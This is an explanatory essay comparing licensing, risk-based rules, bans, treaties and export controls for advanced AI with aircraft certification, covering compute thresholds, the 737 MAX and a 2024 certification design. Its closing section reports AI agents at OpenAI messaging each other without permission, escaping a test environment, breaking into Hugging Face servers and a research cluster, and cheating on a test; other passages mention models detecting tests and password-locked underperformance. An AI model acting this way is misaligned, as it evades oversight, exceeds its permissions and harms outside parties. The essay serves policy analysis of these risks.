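# Licensing, risk limits, bans and treaties for advanced AI compared

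## Five ways to limit a dangerous technology

The regulation of advanced AI consists of the laws, government orders and international agreements that aim to keep the most capable AI systems from causing large-scale harm. Most of it is very new. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that, until recently, governments learned of a new model when its developer announced it, unless the developer chose to tell them earlier. As of late 2026, proposals range from making companies publish a safety plan to banning the technology altogether. One approach between these two is familiar from aviation, where a regulator certifies a design against stated limits on risk. Much of the current debate is about whether that approach could achieve what a ban would.

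### Frontier models and how the law finds them

Most of these rules concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, defines the frontier by performance, as models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. This definition is hard to use in a statute because nobody can apply it until the model exists and someone has tested it, and a competitor's next release can change whether the model qualifies. Legislators have mostly defined frontier models by the amount of computation instead.

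Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, by running large amounts of data through it. The laws count the total floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training, each roughly one addition or multiplication. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ in a week at full speed. Ten thousand of these chips would need a little over five weeks to reach $10^{25}$ operations, the main threshold in the EU's AI Act. In practice, chips run well below full speed, and at half speed training would take more than ten weeks.

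The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on the Act, accepts two ways of estimating the total. A developer can start from the hardware:

$$C = N \cdot L \cdot H \cdot U$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $L$ the time in seconds, $H$ each chip's peak speed and $U$ the fraction of that speed it actually achieved. For large language models of the usual design there is also a shortcut, $C \approx 6PD$, with $P$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Each parameter costs about six operations per token, two when the model makes its prediction and four when the training procedure works out the correction. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens comes to $7.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. The Commission tolerates an error of 30%.

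Deciding what to include in the total is harder than adding it up. The Commission includes fine-tuning, which is further training after the first long run, and the generation of private synthetic data, including samples the developer discarded. It excludes testing, failed experiments and the computation used to train a larger "parent" model from which a smaller one learns. Heim and Koessler would have counted only the first long run because fine-tuning usually added about 1%. That was reasonable in 2024, but according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, later training by trial and error and the computation a model uses while answering have since become more important, so counting only the first run now misses more.

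Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds mainly on practical grounds. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing trade secrets. It is hard to reduce without weakening the model. It also tracks cost, so a threshold can spare small firms. They estimate that $10^{25}$ FLOP cost about 7 million dollars in chip time and $10^{26}$ about 70 million. Compute tracks danger less closely. More computation tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk, but none of these links is exact. They conclude that regulators should use a compute threshold to choose which models to examine, and then base the developer's obligations on what the examination finds.

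Training-compute thresholds can miss risky models and catch ordinary ones. ESM3, a biology model, took about $10^{24}$ FLOP to train, which is below the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate it, since the Act allows designation on other grounds. A developer can also stay below a threshold by using more computation when the model runs. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives an illustrative, unmeasured example of a capability that might need $10^{26}$ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but only $10^{24}$ in one that tries many answers and reasons at length. Meanwhile, more ordinary products are crossing the EU threshold. The median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is 45 models above $10^{25}$ FLOP at the end of 2025 and 165 at the end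 of 2028. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of models covered, but better training methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

Outsiders also have trouble checking how much computation a model used. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks model sizes, at one point estimated OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at $6.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites Epoch's figures for May 2026, which put the same model above $10^{26}$. When Epoch infers computation from test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A regulator enforcing a threshold therefore needs records from the developer or the cloud provider.

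### The harms at issue

Four harms come up again and again.

- **Biological weapons:** a model with expert knowledge could help a novice make a pathogen, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule this out.
- **Cyberattack:** models can find and exploit software flaws with little help, and the UK AI Security Institute, in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task they could complete was doubling every 4.7 months.
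- **Loss of control:** an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it, a danger that IFP, the Institute for Progress, illustrates with an incident of July 2026 in which unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over a company computing cluster and attacked outside services.
- **Automated AI research:** models that do the work of building their successors could bring the other dangers forward and leave humans with less oversight of the process.

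### The instruments

*Licensing* forbids an activity until a regulator has approved it. Belfield's examples are rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments, where the regulator must first be confident that the risks are low. In certification, which is closely related, the regulator or a delegate formally finds that a design meets stated safety requirements.

*Risk-based regulation* sets duties that grow with the harm a product could do. It may include prior approval, but often the product can be released without it while the duties apply. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms can open without permission, and only those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks of their services.

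A *ban* prohibits building or using a class of technology. In 2001 Britain made it a crime to place a cloned human embryo in a woman's womb, and no one could gain an exemption by offering evidence of safety. Some bans last only until someone has met stated conditions. These are harder to tell apart from licensing, because a licence for which no applicant can yet qualify has much the same effect.

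A *treaty* binds states. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspection of their nuclear material. A treaty can use any of the other instruments. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, is a ban with an inspectorate. Treaties add the problem of verification, because each party wants to know that the others are complying but none wants foreigners inspecting its laboratories.

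An *export control* forbids sending listed goods, software or technology to certain foreign countries or persons without a government licence. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinate their export controls on nuclear materials and equipment. Such controls work best where few companies can make the controlled item. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each dual-use good on the Group's list, but only one to three companies at many steps in the AI chip supply chain.

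### What to ask of each rule

Two rules with the same label can differ greatly in strength, depending first on whether they control chips, training runs, finished models, companies or particular uses. Controls on chips can restrict developers who never speak to a regulator, but they also restrict buyers who want the chips for something harmless.

Rules also differ in when they apply. Belfield sketches a system in which regulators would approve the largest training runs in advance and later decide whether the finished model may go on the market. Between those two decisions, the developer may be using the model internally for months. The OpenAI models that escaped in July 2026 were still at that stage, and *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) reports that they escaped during a security test. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered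 them. A rule that applies after release comes too late for open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters and the developer cannot recall the copies.

The burden of proof probably matters more than most summaries of these laws suggest. Either the developer must show that a model is safe enough, or the government must show that it is too dangerous. This choice would matter little if the evidence were good, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, and that results from tests before release do not reliably predict what happens afterwards. With such weak evidence, the side that has to prove its case will often lose.

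The standard of proof can take several forms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes between compute thresholds, capability thresholds (what a model can do) and risk thresholds (how likely and severe the resulting harm would be). Aviation regulators use risk thresholds, which come closest to what the public cares about but are the hardest to estimate for AI.

Finally, rules differ in reach, meaning the developers, countries and harms they cover. The American state bills that CSIS compares define catastrophe by thresholds such as 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage, while the EU's list of serious incidents also includes violations of fundamental rights. Even a strict national law leaves a developer abroad free to train the same model, unless the law also governs access to the domestic market or to chips.

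### Two ways for a regulator to be wrong

A regulator can approve a model that turns out to be dangerous, or block one that would have been safe. Approving a dangerous model may hurt people who never used it, including people in countries that had no say in the decision. Blocking a safe one hurts the developer and its investors, who will complain at once, and people who would have benefited but may never find out. Drug regulators face the same difficulty, because patients injured by a bad drug can usually be identified, while deaths among patients waiting for a good one show up only in statistics, if at all.

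A little arithmetic shows why developers and the public can disagree even when they share all the evidence. Let $p$ be the probability that a model is dangerous, $H$ the harm if the regulator approves a dangerous one, and $B$ the benefit lost if the regulator blocks a safe one. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

$$pH > (1-p)B, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{B}{B+H}.$$

Suppose the harm from a dangerous model would be 99 times the benefit from a safe one. Society then does better to block any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. A developer who would collect the whole benefit but bear only a tenth of the harm breaks even at about 9%. If the chance were 5%, the developer would release the model in good faith, but the public would want it stopped. These numbers are invented, and in reality users take a good part of the benefit, which lowers the developer's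 break-even point. The developer's break-even point still stays above society's as long as its share of the harm is smaller than its share of the benefit.

A regulator that wrongly blocks a model can approve it the next month, but a dangerous open-weight model stays in circulation once released. This difference favours caution about any single model. It is a weaker argument for a whole system of regulation, because rules also tend to stay in place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. IFP adds that a government caught unprepared by a disaster might impose a cruder measure, such as a broad ban on new data centres.

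### From 2023 to 2026

CFR's *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* recounts that in March 2023 thousands of scientists and technology leaders signed an open letter asking for a six-month moratorium on advanced models. According to CSIS, OpenAI advocated licensing for the most powerful models that same year. President Biden's executive order that October imposed only reporting duties above $10^{26}$ FLOP, and President Trump later revoked it. California's governor vetoed a demanding state bill in September 2024. The laws that California and New York enacted in 2025 were milder and mostly require the largest developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own,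 and the White House briefly considered reviewing such models before release. Its order in June created only a voluntary scheme, yet on June 12 the government used export controls to cut off non-US citizens from Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked Washington to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development. Anthropic had proposed only disclosure rules in 2025, but by early December 2026 it and several members of Congress had put forward plans that would let the government block a model.

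## Civil aviation: how aircraft are certified

No airline may carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a government authority has found that the design meets published safety requirements, which include numerical limits on how often dangerous failures may happen. The manufacturer must supply the evidence. In the United States the authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and in Europe it is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). They oversee Boeing and Airbus, which sell most of the world's large passenger jets. Both agencies follow the same international outline, so the American process gives a fair idea of how certification works elsewhere.

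### From application to type certificate

A manufacturer first needs a type certificate, which covers the design and not any individual aircraft. The company briefs the FAA on its plans and applies, and they then work out which rules the design must meet. These rules are called the certification basis. Most of them come from the standing federal rules for large aircraft, which the government has amended more than 130 times, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation.

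When a design has a feature that the rules do not cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021), a study for the US Congress, reports that the agency increasingly relies on them because flight-deck automation and control software change so quickly. Certification can therefore begin before the rules are complete, but only if the regulator understands the new feature well enough to write a rule for it.

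Next, the manufacturer drafts certification plans that specify whether it will show compliance with each rule by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. The FAA decides whether the methods are sound and what result would count as a pass. Agreeing on this in advance makes it harder for either side to change the criteria after seeing the results.

Testing is the most rigorous phase, according to the FAA's *How it Works* (2026). Inspectors check that the prototypes match the drawings, engineers review the manufacturer's data and safety assessments, and the agency then authorises official flight tests. The prototypes fly on experimental certificates and carry test crews but no paying passengers. A final board confirms that the manufacturer has met every requirement before the FAA issues the type certificate. The FAA says the whole process takes five to nine years for a new type and three to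 five for an amended version of an existing one.

### Production, operation and grounding

The manufacturer also needs a production certificate to build the aircraft in quantity. The FAA issues it after auditing the factory and its quality controls. Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design. Airlines and pilots need separate licences, and an FAA board determines what training pilots need for each aircraft type.

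Aviation combines licensing with risk-based regulation, since the requirements loosen as fewer people are at risk. The strictest rules apply to aeroplanes with 20 or more seats or a takeoff weight above 19,000 pounds. Smaller aeroplanes face easier rules. Light sport aircraft with one or two seats need only meet industry standards, and powered ultralights that weigh less than 254 pounds empty need no certificate.

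A type certificate normally stays valid indefinitely, but the FAA keeps collecting evidence about the design. Airlines and repair stations must report serious failures and defects, as Elias describes, and the agency looks for patterns in their reports. It also receives recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate body that investigates accidents. When the FAA finds a defect, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or replace a part, or to update software. It can also ground every aircraft of the type.

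### How often a failure may happen

The numerical limits apply to failure conditions, which are states of the aircraft, such as the loss of all hydraulic power, that one or more faults could cause. The manufacturer lists these conditions and classifies each by its worst possible effect. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guidance on the main safety rule for aircraft systems, sets out lower permitted frequencies for more severe conditions.

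| Failure condition | Typical effects | Permitted frequency, in words | Upper limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | Probable | about $10^{-3}$ (no calculation required) |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | about $10^{-5}$ |
| Hazardous | Crew may be unable to do its job reliably, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | about $10^{-7}$ |
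| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | about $10^{-9}$ |

The last figure, one in a billion, goes back to the 1960s, when British regulators were preparing to certify Concorde. They estimated that airliners had about one severe accident per million flight hours, and that faults in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of these. A new design, they reasoned, should do no worse, so all its catastrophic system failures together should happen less than once in ten million hours. Checking that total would have meant analysing every system on the aircraft and adding up the results, which they considered impractical. They therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

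$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight hour}$$

The best-known number in aviation safety combines two rough estimates with an assumption made for convenience. The FAA adopted it in 1982 and has kept it since, on the grounds that aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe.

An aircraft type with 1,000 aircraft in service, each flying 3,000 hours a year, accumulates 3 million flight hours a year. At that rate, a major failure condition exactly at its probability limit would occur about 30 times a year across the fleet. A hazardous one would occur about once every three years, and a catastrophic one about once every 333 years. Over 30 years of service, the chance of that catastrophic failure occurring at least once is just under 9%. If the type had 100 catastrophic failure conditions, all at the limit, the fleet would suffer about nine catastrophic failures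 in 30 years.

Nine crashes would be hard to reconcile with the FAA's definition of an "extremely improbable" failure, which is one that nobody expects to occur in the whole operating life of all aircraft of that type. Real fleets do better than this, presumably because many failure conditions are much less likely than their limits allow. The figures are meant for judging individual designs, and the FAA warns against treating them as targets for the accident rate. A design that meets them can still fail certification if experience shows that the failure can happen.

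### Reaching one in a billion

A manufacturer cannot demonstrate a rate of $10^{-9}$ by flying prototypes, since even the whole fleet in the example would need more than three centuries to accumulate a billion hours. Engineers calculate it instead, from the known failure rates of components and the ways in which their failures can combine. Suppose an aircraft has two flight computers, either of which can do the job alone, and each fails about once in 30,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both in the same hour is

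$$\left(\frac{1}{30{,}000}\right)^2 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-9}.$$

The calculation assumes that the two computers fail independently. If they share a power supply that fails once in a million hours, the chance of losing both is about $10^{-6}$ per hour, a thousand times higher than calculated. The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to look for common causes of failure, including equipment installed too close together and maintenance mistakes. It also treats failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

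That definition matters because a second rule says that no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. The original Concorde standard relied on this rule so heavily that it gave no number for individual catastrophic conditions. The rule probably contributes as much to safety as the famous figure, because an engineer can check whether a design has a backup much more confidently than whether a failure rate is $10^{-9}$ or $10^{-8}$.

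Backups can also fail without anyone noticing. Under the guidance, manufacturers should eliminate these failures where they can, and otherwise limit how long they can go undetected. One accepted way is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks below 1 in 1,000. A backup that fails on average once in 100,000 hours would then need checking more often than every 100 hours.

These calculations leave out human error because the FAA does not consider it feasible to put a probability on mistakes by pilots or mechanics. If a warning is recognisable and the response does not overload the crew, the manufacturer may assume that the pilots will respond correctly. Specialists and simulator tests can check this assumption, but it is not based on a failure rate.

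### Software

Software also falls outside the one-in-a-billion limit. A manufacturer can measure how often a pump wears out, but a programming error is present from the first flight and causes trouble whenever certain inputs occur. Engineers can test every case in a simple system, but complex systems have too many possible states, so the FAA accepts evidence about how the manufacturer developed the software.

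The main standard is DO-178C, which RTCA, a technical standards body, published in 2011. It has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) explains that at level A, engineers must be able to trace each system requirement through two levels of software requirements to the source code and the tests. They must also be able to trace every piece of code back to the requirement that justifies it. Code with no requirement behind it counts against the manufacturer even if it works, because nobody has established what it is for.

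The evidence includes records of reviews, analyses and tests, and it has to pass examination by someone other than the person who produced it. The standard requires more independence at the higher levels. A manufacturer that meets the standard has shown that it worked carefully and tested the software against its requirements, but it has not measured a failure rate. A level A approval therefore does not prove that the software fails less than once in a billion hours. Careful coding also does little to help when a requirement is wrong.

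### The safety record

Commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident per 16 million flights, according to the 2025 essay *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*. If an average flight lasts two hours, that is one per 32 million flight hours, about a thirtieth of the rate British regulators assumed for Concorde. Deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall by a factor of about 100.

Certification does not account for all of the improvement in safety, since engines, navigation and pilot training also improved over the same decades. Regulators also had past accidents to learn from. They could derive a limit for Concorde because airlines had already flown enough hours, and had enough crashes, to establish an accident rate. The essay argues that AI offers regulators neither the 50 years nor a single outcome as easy to count as a safe landing.

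### The Boeing 737 MAX

The worst recent failure of the certification system involved the Boeing 737 MAX, which had gone through the whole process. Boeing applied in January 2012 to certify it as an amended version of the 737, a design the FAA had first approved in 1967. The new model had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two sensors measuring its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

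Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work. American regulators have delegated such tasks since the 1920s, and the FAA insists that delegation under its supervision has never been self-certification. It has practical reasons to delegate. Elias counts about 1,350 staff in the certification service in 2021, overseeing some 1,600 manufacturers, with only about 40 people in the Seattle office that dealt mainly with Boeing's airliners. But the company still pays the employees who act for the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, almost 40% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

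Boeing changed the design of MCAS in March 2016, after test flights had begun. In September the FAA delegated approval of the flight control computer, including MCAS, to Boeing. FAA pilots tested the system in flight, but government auditors later found that the agency did not receive a full account of how it worked until January 2019, almost two years after approving the aircraft in March 2017.

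The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reconstructs the events surrounding two MAX crashes. On October 28, 2018, a newly fitted sensor on a Lion Air MAX in Indonesia gave false readings, and MCAS began forcing the nose down. A third pilot riding in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew which switches would cut power to the moving tail surface. They landed safely, but the captain's maintenance report did not mention the switches. The next day another crew took off in the same aircraft and fought MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157.

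In late November 2018, between the two crashes, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX would cause 2.68 deaths per million flight hours, about 27 times the agency's limit of one per ten million. Without a software fix, the agency expected about 15 crashes over the life of the fleet. It nevertheless judged that new instructions to pilots would contain the risk until July 2019, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. After the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the MAX immediately. The FAA followed on March 13, 2019, and its order lasted 20 months. The FAA's analysis had correctly identified the danger, but exceeding the risk limit did not automatically ground an aircraft.

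MCAS depended on one sensor but passed a rule against catastrophic single failures, apparently because of how Boeing classified the failure. A malfunction that pilots can be relied on to correct does not count as catastrophic, so the rule does not apply to it. Boeing had made faulty assumptions about how pilots would respond, and many pilots did not know that MCAS existed. The mistake came before any calculation, so a stricter limit than $10^{-9}$ would not have caught it.

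Investigators disagreed about how much of the system to blame. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, whose Democratic staff wrote its report, called the FAA's oversight grossly insufficient and blamed regulatory capture. The committee also found, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020), that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the aircraft had complied with the regulations, so the committee concluded that the regulations themselves were at fault. A panel appointed by the Secretary of Transportation was more favourable. It considered delegation an appropriate tool and thought that treating the MAX as an entirely new type would not have made it safer, but it wanted closer study of how a changed part affects the rest of the aircraft. The two views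 are compatible on the main point, which is that every step of certification can follow the rules without anyone examining the whole aircraft.

Boeing also faced a criminal charge of deceiving the FAA about MCAS. In January 2021 it agreed to pay a $243.6 million penalty and more than $2.2 billion in compensation to airlines and victims' families in return for deferred prosecution. Certification relies heavily on what the applicant chooses to disclose, and Congress tried to fix that reliance first.

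The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any automated system that can alter an airliner's flight path and how it might fail, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The FAA must vet the manufacturers' employees who certify on its behalf, and supervisors may not legally interfere with them. The agency may no longer reward its own staff for meeting certification deadlines, and it must check a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots before delegating a safety assessment. Congress still allows the FAA to delegate certification work, and authorised $27 million a year for three years to hire more experts.

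The FAA has since delegated less and set up advisory boards to take a second look at new designs, starting with the repaired MAX and then the Boeing 777X, according to the FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*. The extra scrutiny takes time, and Broderick reports in *How The Boeing 737 MAX Crashes Derailed A Century Of Delegation* that approvals are slower than ever, partly because of the 2020 law.

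### Recognition between countries

An airliner would be of little use if it could fly only in the country that certified it. The Convention on International Civil Aviation, signed in Chicago in 1944, therefore requires each member state to accept the airworthiness certificate of an aircraft registered in another member state, provided that the rules behind the certificate meet international minimum standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets those standards, and Annex 8 to the Convention lays out the process for type certification.

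National authorities, not ICAO, certify aircraft, and they generally accept each other's type certificates under bilateral agreements. For example, the FAA usually accepts EASA's approval of an Airbus, and EASA usually accepts the FAA's approval of a Boeing. This system gives countries a commercial reason to maintain their standards, because a country whose rules fall below the minimum can lose recognition and therefore access to foreign markets and routes.

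Recognition does not oblige a state to always trust another regulator, as the early groundings of the MAX showed. After the FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, Brazil, Canada, Britain and the European Union followed within about two months, but China was still negotiating the terms of test flights in July 2021.

Pilot standards vary much more than aircraft standards. The United States requires airline pilots to have 1,500 flying hours, while the international minimum for a first officer can be as low as 240. Elias notes that the FAA has little influence over how foreign airlines train the crews of American-built jets. Both captains in the MAX crashes had flown more than 5,000 hours on 737s, so inexperience alone does not explain the crashes. But any safety assessment that relies on what pilots will do depends partly on rules that the certifying authority does not write.

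### Machine learning inside aircraft

Aviation regulators have trouble certifying machine learning even when the system is small and does only one thing. The certification process for conventional software depends on tracing each piece of code to a requirement. Training a neural network sets thousands or millions of numerical weights, and no engineer can say which requirement a given weight serves. Testing cannot replace this tracing, because no finite set of tests covers every input a network may receive.

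EASA's draft approach adds steps to the usual development process. Engineers traditionally draw that process as a V, with requirements and design down one side and tests up the other. EASA's version is a W, with extra strokes for training the model, checking how it learned and verifying the result. Applicants must define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that it behaves stably in all of them, including rare cases.

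According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), researchers have so far shown only that machine learning can satisfy conventional processes up to level C, the middle of the five levels. One example is a system that recognises runway signs. Mathematical proof can go further for very small networks. The tool Reluplex proved ten safety properties of early collision-avoidance networks, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with network size.

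Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center tried a different solution, also for collision avoidance. The next generation of collision avoidance systems, ACAS X, chooses its advice to pilots from a precomputed table. The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes, while a current flight management computer has about half a gigabyte of memory. A neural network can compress the table, but it gets some entries wrong, and a wrong entry could send an aircraft towards the one it should avoid.

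Their design, called a Safety Net, adds a second, much smaller table of corrections to the network. The researchers run the network on every entry in the original table and store the correct answer wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the computer checks the table of corrections first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. The networks they selected got at least 97% of entries right, and with the corrections the system matched the original table on every entry. It needed almost a thousand times less storage space for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times less for vertical ones.

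The guarantee holds only at the points in the table, and a real aircraft will usually be somewhere between them. The experiments also used simplified versions of ACAS X, and the tables for the full system are up to 10,000 times larger. A more basic limitation is that the method requires an existing, complete list of right answers. No such list exists for a camera that reads runway signs, because nobody can write down every image it might see.

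EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation electronics, set December 2026 as its target for ED-324, the first aviation standard dedicated to AI. According to Zietsman, it calls for tracing data and models instead of code, and for statistical limits on performance instead of fully predictable behaviour.

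## A 2024 design for certifying AI models

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) proposed using aviation regulators' certification procedure on the largest neural networks, at a time when those regulators were working out how to certify small ones. The developer of a frontier model would need permission from a new federal agency before training it and again before anyone used it. Salvador thinks the procedure transfers well because an AI model, like an airliner, goes through design, an expensive build, testing and long service. The proposal specifies which documents the developer and the agency would exchange at each stage, so a reader can work out what the agency would know and when it could refuse permission.

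### Permission to train

The developer first reports how much computation it plans to use for training, including fine-tuning. A model above $10^{26}$ FLOP needs certification. The developer can normally go ahead with a model below that threshold, but the agency could still review one that falls just short or has an unusual design. No known model had reached the threshold when Salvador wrote in August 2024, but at least one has since.

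A developer might understate the figure, but Salvador considers this one of the easier problems. Few data centres can handle a run of that size, inspectors can audit them, and the government could require cloud providers to check who their customers are.

Keeping the threshold meaningful is harder. Salvador cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, while the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years. Over four years, the cost of matching a given model therefore falls by a factor of

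$$2^{48/8} \times 2^{48/24} = 64 \times 4 = 256.$$

A model that cost 150 million dollars in 2024 would cost about 600,000 dollars to match in 2028. Salvador, quoting a similar projection, worries that the agency could end up supervising anyone with a few chips. This seems to confuse the effects of cheaper hardware and better algorithms. Only cheaper hardware brings more developers up to a fixed compute threshold, and a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP would still cost almost 40 million dollars in 2028. Missing models looks like a bigger problem for the agency than having too many to supervise, because most of the fall in cost comes from better algorithms, which let a developer build an equally capable model with less computation that the agency might never see.

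A developer whose model is above the threshold applies for a training authorisation. The application describes the model's architecture, training data, intended uses and training schedule, as well as the safety measures and the security at every site that will hold the model. The developer must also predict how the model will perform at a series of checkpoints, when the developer saves and tests a copy of the unfinished model. A board of agency officials and independent machine-learning experts examines the application. The board can refuse it if they cannot verify the reasoning behind the predictions, or if the safety and security measures are not in place.

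The amount of protection depends on those predictions. A developer that overestimates its model pays for unneeded security, while one that underestimates its model risks having the board halt the run. Salvador hopes this will encourage accurate forecasts.

Salvador's main reason for stepping in this early is the risk of theft. A foreign government could copy a model's weights as soon as training ends, before the developer has decided whether to release it, and would then have the model without paying to train it.

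### Training under supervision

During the run, inspectors check that the developer is following the authorised plan, and the developer tests the model at each checkpoint. If the results fall outside the predicted range, the developer must revise its predictions for the rest of the run and, if it now expects a much stronger model, improve its security. The board can also stop the run. Salvador gives the example of stopping when a model a third of the way through training already matches the best in existence and is still expected to improve substantially.

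While the model is being trained, the agency and the developer prepare for the decision on release. The agency leads work on the certification basis, which lists the requirements the model must meet. The developer leads work on a certification plan, which gives the tests that will show compliance with each requirement. In aviation, this planning comes before any testing of the aircraft. Training a frontier model takes several months, so planning during training should save time.

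The certification basis is probably the weakest part of the design. Aviation rules can be precise and easy to test. One requires emergency lighting to work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Salvador's examples for AI include a maximum rate of harmful answers on a test of social bias, and a rule that a model able to browse the web must follow websites' instructions to automated visitors. Neither would do much to prevent a catastrophe, and Salvador does not attempt a full list of requirements.

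Salvador calls the difficulty of writing the list perhaps the most serious threat to the whole idea. Nobody has much experience of large-scale harm from AI, and regulators may assume that future harms will resemble past ones. A model could also meet every requirement separately and still be dangerous because several small failures combine. The FAA, for example, examined and flight-tested the 737 MAX before certifying it, but nobody had evaluated the MCAS software as a complete, integrated function.

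### Permission to deploy

Once training ends, the developer runs the planned tests, using methods meant to draw out the model's worst behaviour. It sends the agency the results, with an argument connecting them to each requirement. The agency has full access to the model, including its weights, and repeats a sample of the tests. Salvador suggests that the agency not tell the developer which tests it repeats.

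That precaution comes from experience with cars. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with software that reduced their emissions only during laboratory tests, and regulators found out in 2015 when an employee disobeyed instructions and told them. AI developers could deceive regulators in new ways. Researchers have shown that a developer can train a model to imitate a weaker one unless the user enters a password. A company could also certify one model and run another, or secretly use an uncertified model for its own work. Salvador knows of no reliable way to detect either practice, and suggests protecting and rewarding employees who report such deception.

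If the evidence that a model meets a requirement is too weak, the board can ask for more or fail the model. The developer may then alter the model, which means repeating many of the tests, or apply for a narrower use. For example, a model that only trusted employees will use might face fewer requirements on bias than a public chatbot. An approved model receives a "deployment card" that lists its permitted uses, and any other use is illegal, even inside the company.

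After approval, the developer must keep testing the model, report incidents and admit inspectors. The agency can fine the developer, or suspend or revoke the certificate.

### The July 2026 incident

The escape of OpenAI's models shows how early a regulator would have to step in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began during training in May. AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) were working on separate problems and had no permission to communicate. They began leaving each other notes in an internal software service, and by May 26 one of them had found a way onto the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. But when the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the people leading the response did not understand why the notes mattered. They closed the security holes they knew about, rebuilt the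 service and resumed testing.

By July 8 the agents were exchanging notes and using the internet again. They were now taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and the agents mostly discussed those. Looking for solutions elsewhere, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and ran their own code on dozens of its servers. They also took over one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's security alert came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in.

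Most of the agents already had the answers they needed but carried on because they had read that the test would also check their method. OpenAI's version of the test did not. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor interviewed in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), thought the system had cheated at an assigned task and had not "gone rogue". The distinction helps explain the behaviour but matters less for deciding when a regulator should intervene.

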